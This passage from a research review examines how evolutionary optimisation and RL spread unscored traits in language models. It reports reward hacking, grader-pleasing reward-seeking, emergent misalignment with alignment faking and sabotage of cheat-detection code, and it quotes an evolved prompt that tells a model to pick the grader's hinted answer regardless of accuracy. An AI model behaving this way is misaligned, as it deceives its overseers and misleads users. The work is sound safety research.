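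The experiment is too small to establish that ES resists exploits. If ES exploited the score in a quarter of runs, all eight runs would still be clean about 10 per cent of the time. The score also didn't depend on whether answers were right. For the training question 3 + 5, "7" would have scored as well as "8". The experiment used KL divergence as an indirect sign that the model had kept its abilities, but a low divergence doesn't guarantee correct answers.

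The result may also depend on how well they tuned GRPO. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they reported 37.3 per cent accuracy on Countdown for ES and at most 14.8 per cent for GRPO. Abdi and colleagues used the same ES code but a different version of GRPO, and got 53.0 per cent for ES and 56.4 per cent for GRPO. The later comparisons by Abdi and colleagues, Hoy and colleagues, and Ba and colleagues measured accuracy and forgetting, but none repeated the test for exploits.

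*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that exploits are frequent in AlphaEvolve, so selecting from a population doesn't prevent them in general. To test whether ES rejects exploits or just fails to find them, researchers could start both methods from a model that already exploits the score. If ES abandoned the exploit while the score stayed the same, that would support the neighbourhood explanation. If it kept the exploit, its earlier success probably came from limited exploration.

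### Exploits written in plain language

An evolutionary method can also evolve a model's instructions, or prompts, instead of its parameters. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) keeps a pool of prompts. It tries one on a batch of tasks, shows the results to a second language model and asks for an improved version. If the new version scores better on the same batch, it joins the pool. GEPA then picks the next prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one task, which stops a single early success from dominating the pool.

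Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tried GEPA in three settings with deliberate flaws in the score:

- multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer that earned the reward
- conversations with deluded users, in which agreeing earned the reward only if the user trusted AI too much
- a word puzzle in which the model had to criticise its own answer, although honest criticism could persuade the grader to mark it down.

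GEPA found the exploits, and the prompts it evolved usually described them openly. One prompt instructed the model to look for checking code in the question and choose the answer given in that code "regardless of the question's content or factual accuracy". With this prompt, the model gave the wrong hinted answer in 98 per cent of the cases that contained one. Models trained by RL in the same settings mentioned their exploits less consistently in their written reasoning.

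The researchers then had a language model delete the instructions that described the exploit. Exploits became less frequent, and performance on the intended task improved. This works because a prompt can state an exploit and a useful instruction in separate sentences, whereas in a trained network the same parameters may produce both the exploit and the useful behavior.

The prompts also contained useless text, much as bloated programs contain useless code. Shortening one prompt from 742 characters to 208 lowered its score only from 0.90 to 0.87.

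The advantage comes from storing what the model learned in ordinary language, so evolving the parameters with ES wouldn't provide it. The experiments also made exploits easier to find and remove than they might be in practice. In most runs, the second model was told to look for exploits, and the model that edited the prompts knew which exploit to delete. All three exploits were simple enough to carry out without written reasoning, and only one model performed the tasks. In two of the three settings, no evolved prompt fully matched RL's score. A few prompts caused exploits without describing them, and Biddulph and Carroll point out that a prompt doesn't need to mention a bad habit the model already has.

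### Evolution, lifetime learning or breeding

Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to argue that training on outward results will give AI models drives that nobody chose. The mathematical link between mutation and gradients does not directly support this comparison, because it applies to random changes in a network's own parameters. Human evolution changed genomes, which build a brain that then learns for decades.

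In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that gradient descent is more like learning within a person's lifetime than like evolution. Evolution gave people ways of learning and built-in rewards, such as pleasure in sweet food, and people's values formed as they learned during their lives. Gradient descent instead directly changes the parameters that produce a model's behaviour. On this view, people like ice cream because eating it has rewarded them, and developers should avoid rewarding behaviour they don't want.

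Developers often can't follow that advice, because they reward unwanted behaviour without noticing. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment, for example, the judge gave high marks for invented formatting tags. Lifetime learning can also produce drives that nobody intended, such as a gambling habit. And different drives can earn the same score under gradient descent, just as they can under evolution. Pope's objection is stronger against using human evolution to estimate how likely a dangerous drive is, because evolution and gradient descent differ in so many ways.

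Others prefer to compare AI training with selective breeding. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that natural selection is a weak analogy because developers can deliberately shape training. He thought that people carefully bred for friendliness would plausibly be friendly in the situations people face now. He expected that such breeding might eventually fail, but only once their abilities were far beyond those of people today.

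Breeding is a better comparison than natural evolution in that someone chooses the score and can change it after seeing the results. But its record is less reassuring than the example of friendliness suggests. Holstein fertility declined for decades before breeders added it to their selection index. Gradient descent assigns credit to parameters more precisely than breeders can to genes, but it depends just as much on what the score includes. Unlike a cow, an AI model might also work out what is being measured, and could then behave well only during tests.

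## What reinforcement learning does to language-model traits it does not score

Breeders who selected cows for milk also changed the cows' fertility, which they weren't scoring. Reinforcement learning (RL) can likewise change traits of language models that it doesn't score. Soubki and colleagues tracked such changes while training small models, and used the Price equation to work out how much of each change came from selection among answers.

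### Answers as a population

Soubki and colleagues treat each combination of a question and an answer as a member of a population, with its probability as its share. If a training step changes an answer's probability from *P* to *P′*, its weight is *ω* = *P′*/*P*, which takes the place of fitness. A trait is any general property of an answer, such as flattery, and *s* is the amount of it. The average trait changes by

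Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E(*ω*Δ*s*)

The average weight is always 1, so dividing by average fitness is unnecessary. The second term is zero for any trait visible in the answer itself, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it.

Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and 70 per cent of the confident answers are correct, compared with 50 per cent of the hesitant ones. A training step makes every correct answer 10 per cent more likely, which makes every wrong answer 15 per cent less likely. The share of confident answers rises from 50 to 51.25 per cent, although the reward does not depend on tone. If training continued until every answer was correct, the share would reach about 58 per cent and then stop rising, because tone would no longer be related to the reward.

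The simplest experiment used a table of probabilities instead of a language model. It had 512 questions with 16 possible answers each, all equally likely at first. Each answer had a hidden quality, and higher quality made a reward more likely. The researchers labelled some answers as having a trait. In some versions the good answers were more likely to have the label, and in others the bad ones were, but the label never affected the reward.

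Over 2,000 rounds of training, the trait became more common when it was correlated with high quality and rarer when it was correlated with low quality. The effect can be large. Suppose half of all answers have the trait, and the underlying tendency to have it has a correlation of 0.5 with quality. If training settled on the best of the 16 possible answers to each question, the share with the trait would rise from half to about 83 per cent. Training couldn't produce the trait when none of the possible answers had it.

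This is hitchhiking in the strict sense, because removing the label from every answer wouldn't have changed any reward. Soubki and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any trait that the reward doesn't explicitly target but that selection makes more or less common, including traits that help earn the reward.

### Hints that were often right

One such trait appeared in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question had four options and, except in some runs, came with a suggestion from the user, such as "My guess is B." The model earned a reward only for a correct answer, whether or not it agreed with the user. The suggestions were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the version. Each version was run three times, with 1,600 questions per run and eight answers per question.

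To find out whether a model had come to rely on the hints, the researchers gave it 512 new questions, each with two different wrong hints. They measured how much more often it chose a particular wrong option when the hint recommended that option than when the hint recommended another. A model that always copies the hints scores 1, and a model that ignores them scores 0, even if it is bad at arithmetic.

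| How often training hints were right | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

If the hints had made no difference to which five of the 18 runs picked up the habit, the chance that all five would be among the nine runs with the most reliable hints would be only about 1.5 per cent. Runs without hints reached 99 per cent accuracy on questions that had no hint, so the model could learn the arithmetic.

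### Why a correct reward spread a bad habit

The reward scored every answer accurately, but it was the same whether the model calculated a correct answer or copied a correct hint from the user. Copying hints that are right 75 per cent of the time earns an average reward of 0.75. A model whose arithmetic is right only 40 per cent of the time earns an average of 0.40 by calculating, so training favours copying. If hints are right only 25 per cent of the time, the same model earns more by calculating.

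A model that learned to calculate with 99 per cent accuracy would get more reward than by copying. But a model that already copies nearly every hint seldom attempts the arithmetic, so it has little chance to improve at it. The training method makes this worse because it compares eight answers to the same question, and the model learns nothing when all eight get the same reward. If 99 per cent of answers copy the hint, all eight copy it on 92 per cent of questions. This would explain why runs with the same hints ended differently. In some, the model's arithmetic probably improved before copying became its usual behaviour.

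Copying the hint earned reward whenever the hint was right, so it wasn't just a by-product of selection for something else. Similarly, the networks that Ellefsen and colleagues evolved did well without recognising food, because food and poison alternated. In both experiments the researchers scored each response correctly, but a regularity in the tests offered an easier way to do well.

Hitchhiking and exploits are therefore harder to tell apart in practice than in the experiment with labelled answers. A developer could separate them by giving the model questions on which the trait doesn't help. If copying had only accompanied good arithmetic, models that copied wrong hints could have stopped copying during training without losing any reward. Here, they would have lost the reward from all the correct hints until their arithmetic improved.

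### Changes inside the model

Some traits don't show in a model's answers. Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 features inside a 2-billion-parameter model during RL training on school mathematics problems. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of components, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of content.

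Before training, the researchers measured how strongly each feature's activity correlated with correct answers. They chose the five features with the highest positive correlations (about 0.25 to 0.27), the five with the strongest negative correlations (about −0.37 to −0.40) and five with almost no correlation. Over 20 training steps, the positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active, while the uncorrelated ones stayed close to their initial level overall. Most of the change happened by about the fifth step, though the model's accuracy kept improving after that.

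The change calculated from the Price equation correlated at 0.98 with the observed change. In the arithmetic experiment, too, the calculated change in hint-following was within 0.016 of the measured change on average. This agreement mainly shows that the researchers sampled enough answers, because the equation is true by definition. The calculation uses the model from both before and after each step, so it accounts for a change that has already happened.

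A correlation measured before training indicated the direction in which a feature would change, but not how far, and features with similar correlations changed differently during training. Nobody worked out what the 15 features represent, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the changes were harmful.

To keep the measurement stable, the researchers had to train only the layers after the one they were observing. Ordinary training changes every layer and may change how a model represents a concept, so a feature that seems to fade could have moved rather than weakened.

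### Longer answers

The length of a model's answers can also change through hitchhiking. One cause is a reward model that favours length. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that length accounted for much of the improvement reported for RL on human preferences. Training on a reward for length alone reproduced most of that improvement.

Even a reward that checks only correctness can lengthen answers, because of how some training methods use it. Many versions of GRPO, the method that compares answers within a group, divide each answer's adjustment by its length. If *A* is how far an answer's reward is above or below the group's average and *L* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words), the adjustment for each token is proportional to

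*A*/*L*

A wrong answer with *A* = −1 receives −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.0025 if it has 400. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. It also encourages short correct answers more than long ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and found that it lengthened wrong answers in particular. Removing the division by length removes this cause of longer wrong answers. Soubki and colleagues left the division out of their arithmetic experiment but included it in the one on school mathematics.

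A model may write more because a harder problem takes more steps, so extra length isn't always a side effect. Unlike bloated code, the extra text can change the result. To test whether it does, researchers could cut the reasoning short at different points and see whether accuracy falls. They could also compare long and short answers to the same question, so that they don't mistake the effect of harder questions for a preference for long answers.

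### Which training pressures spread a trait

If a model becomes more flattering during RL, the Price equation can show that training made flattering answers more likely. It doesn't show whether this happened because the grader rewarded flattery itself or because flattering answers were more often correct. Developers need to know which, because a better grader would fix the first problem but not the second.

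Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called trait selection decomposition. It describes mathematically the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can measure them instead of relying on intuition. The researchers tested it on several models and RL set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many tasks, such as seeking reward.

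A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model has 1,000 training steps, divided equally among several kinds of task. A narrow habit that suits one kind of task starts with a weight of 0.1 and gains 2 per cent on each step that uses that kind of task. A general habit of working out what the grader rewards starts at 0.0001 but gains 1 per cent on every step.

| Kinds of task | Steps on each | Final weight of a narrow habit | Final weight of the general habit |
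|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 40 million | 2.1 |
| 5 | 200 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

Varied training strengthens the general habit no more than uniform training does. The general habit becomes dominant with ten kinds of task because each narrow habit then gets too little practice to stay stronger.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which more varied training can offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales, so offsetting each tenfold reduction in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety of training by a roughly constant factor.

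These calculations assume that strengthening a general habit on one task also strengthens it on the others. If a model learned to study its grader separately for each task, that habit would be as narrow as the others, and a variety of tasks would give it no advantage.

When Thompson selected circuits at several temperatures, the circuits depended less on any particular temperature. Varied training might likewise stop a language model from depending on the quirks of a single task. But it might also favour a habit of pleasing whoever does the grading, because every task has a grader.

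### Whether RL teaches models to please the grader

On most training tasks, a model earns the same reward whether it is trying to please the grader or to help the user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) separated these two motives by changing what models believed.

Researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of an RL run that included no safety training, and trained each on invented documents. These taught it that its grader preferred one thing while someone else, such as its users or developers, preferred another. A model that aims mainly to do the task or serve the user should behave much the same after learning what the grader prefers. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often than earlier ones.

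Højmark and colleagues had expected this because satisfying the grader earns reward under almost any scoring rule. Earlier research on the same run had also found that the model reasoned more about graders as training progressed. The new experiment is stronger evidence, since a model can mention its grader without trying to satisfy it. But four versions from one run are limited evidence for a general claim about RL.

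*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after RL on tasks with checkable answers, but did not replicate the effect. The replication was one person's course project, and the two models differ in too many ways to identify why the results differed. Still, it shows that RL on correct answers doesn't make every model a reward-seeker that this test can detect.

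A better test of the explanation would be to train copies of the same model on more and less varied sets of tasks, keeping the total amount of training the same. If variety matters, reward-seeking should increase with the number of kinds of task.

### Harm that spreads from an exploit

A language model that learns one exploit may also start to misbehave in ways that training never rewarded. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely.

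MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by RL on real coding tasks from Anthropic where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to share its developers' aims. When it worked on code meant to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage that code about 12 per cent of the time.

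Selection among the answers in training can't fully explain the sabotage or the cooperation with criminals, because the coding tasks rewarded neither. Pleiotropy is a closer comparison, since the same parameters may affect both cheating on tests and other misconduct. Models learn from human writing that people who cheat in one way often behave badly in others, so reinforcing the cheating may strengthen a character that also misbehaves in other ways.

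Ordinary safety training on conversations only partly repaired the damage. The model then behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked better:

- preventing the model from learning the exploit in the first place
- using a wider range of situations in safety training
- telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, which they call inoculation prompting.

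With inoculation, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to much other misconduct. A plausible reason is that a model with permission to cheat isn't disobeying anyone, so the training doesn't reinforce disobedience. Like a compensating mutation, inoculation reduces the other harms but leaves their cause in place, so developers would still have to deal with the exploit.

The researchers supplied the information about exploits and chose tasks on which cheating was possible. Their experiment is good evidence that harm can spread this way, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

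### Good behaviour can spread too

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, tested the reverse at OpenAI. They wrote realistic conversations that might lead a model to overstate a scientific result or resist correction, for example, and used RL to reward traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare. These conversations made up a small part of the training, and most of the rest was standard RL.

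A model trained with RL on conversations meant to train beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a model with the same starting point and the same amount of RL computation but no such conversations. The benchmarks covered deception, exploits and harmful advice, among other things. Many of them measure overlapping qualities, so they aren't 53 independent tests, but they used different tasks and grading methods from the training.

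Two further comparisons show that the gains extended to subjects the model hadn't practised. When all the beneficial-trait conversations were about health, the model also became less likely to deceive or use exploits in other areas. When Jagadeesh and colleagues left health and science out of the training conversations, the model's answers to medical questions still improved. The gains are therefore hard to explain as memorised responses to familiar situations.

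The improvements also withstood some attempts to undo them. Prompts that asked the model to adopt a harmful character had less effect on it than on the comparison model, while prompts that asked for helpful behaviour worked about equally well on both. In another test, the researchers trained models on bad medical advice. The model with beneficial-trait RL was somewhat less affected on medical questions and much less affected outside medicine. But the comparison model in this test had received no RL, so ordinary RL may explain part of the difference.

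Outside researchers Samyani and Jozdien (2026) partly reproduced the findings in *Beneficial Trait RL*. After 100 steps of RL, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, improved on subjects left out of the training and resisted harmful prompts better. The gains were much weaker with other models. The researchers suggest that their artificial training data may not have been good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

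This is evidence against the idea that effects outside the score are usually harmful. It doesn't show that good traits will appear without being rewarded, because Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good behaviour directly and measured how far it spread. It also doesn't show which influence would be stronger in a model rewarded for honesty in some tasks and for exploits in others.

### Models trained on their own answers

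In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether small tendencies grow when a model learns from text that an earlier version wrote. They studied seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. They trained a model on examples of one trait, had it write new text, trained a fresh copy of the original model on that text, and repeated the process, so only the text passed from one cycle to the next.

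The unscored traits mostly faded or stayed about the same. In one set of experiments, where models wrote documents instead of replies, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. Roe and colleagues counted growth as substantial if the trait's rating in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's, on a scale up to 100.

Whether a trait grew also depended on small details. Superstitious optimism grew with 24 initial examples and 30 or 40 new answers per cycle, but with 26 initial examples it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. Larger sets of new answers usually kept a trait steady, in some cases for at least 20 cycles, just as chance matters less in larger populations.

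The covariance view can explain why the traits seldom grew. When a model is trained on the previous model's text, it learns to imitate all of it, whether or not a passage shows the trait. Training doesn't systematically favour passages with more of the trait, so little selection takes place. The traits faded because the copying was imperfect, so their fading doesn't show that selection removes such traits.

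Roe and colleagues then added selection through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. They treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, and continued to train the same model instead of starting again. Optimism and a mystical, emotional tone now often grew from cycle to cycle, and in some runs became extreme. The latest model showed more of these traits than the original, so preferring its answers also meant preferring the traits.

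When each cycle restarted from the original model, the growth mostly stopped. It occurred in only one configuration, where it ended after the second cycle. Restarting can limit a trait's growth because continued training lets changes accumulate in the parameters.

When a trait grew strongly, the writing often got worse too. One model trained to be optimistic ended up writing mostly emojis associated with luck. Models trained by DPO stayed more coherent, but their sentences became very short. Developers would probably notice this damage, but a trait could cause problems well before then. The experiment also assumed that newer answers always beat older ones. Real users might prefer some extra warmth but reject an extreme version, which would stop the growth earlier.

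### Penalising a trait

If developers can measure an unwanted trait, they can subtract it from the reward. Soubki and colleagues suggest

*r*_new = *r*_task − *λs*

where *r*_task is the original reward, *s* is the amount of the trait and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. For a trait that is either present or absent, the penalty cancels the average advantage when *λ* equals the difference in reward between answers with the trait and answers without it. If flattering answers earn 0.7 on average and others earn 0.5, *λ* would have to be 0.2. This is the same calculation as Poli and McPhee's penalty for program length, and it has the same difficulty, because the right value changes as training proceeds.

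Penalising visible signs of a trait can also teach a model to conceal the trait instead of losing it.

Sometimes developers can change the training tasks instead of adding a penalty. In the arithmetic experiment, models didn't learn to copy when the hints were right only 25 per cent of the time. At that rate, copying was no better than guessing at random among four options. This approach works only if developers know which regularity a model might rely on. Soubki and colleagues knew because they had written the hints themselves.

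They recommend measuring unwanted traits throughout RL, not just at the end. In their mathematics experiment, the internal features had mostly stopped changing after a quarter of the training or less. Comparing only the first and last versions of the model would have revealed the changes, but not that they happened early enough for developers to stop the run and correct its tasks or reward.
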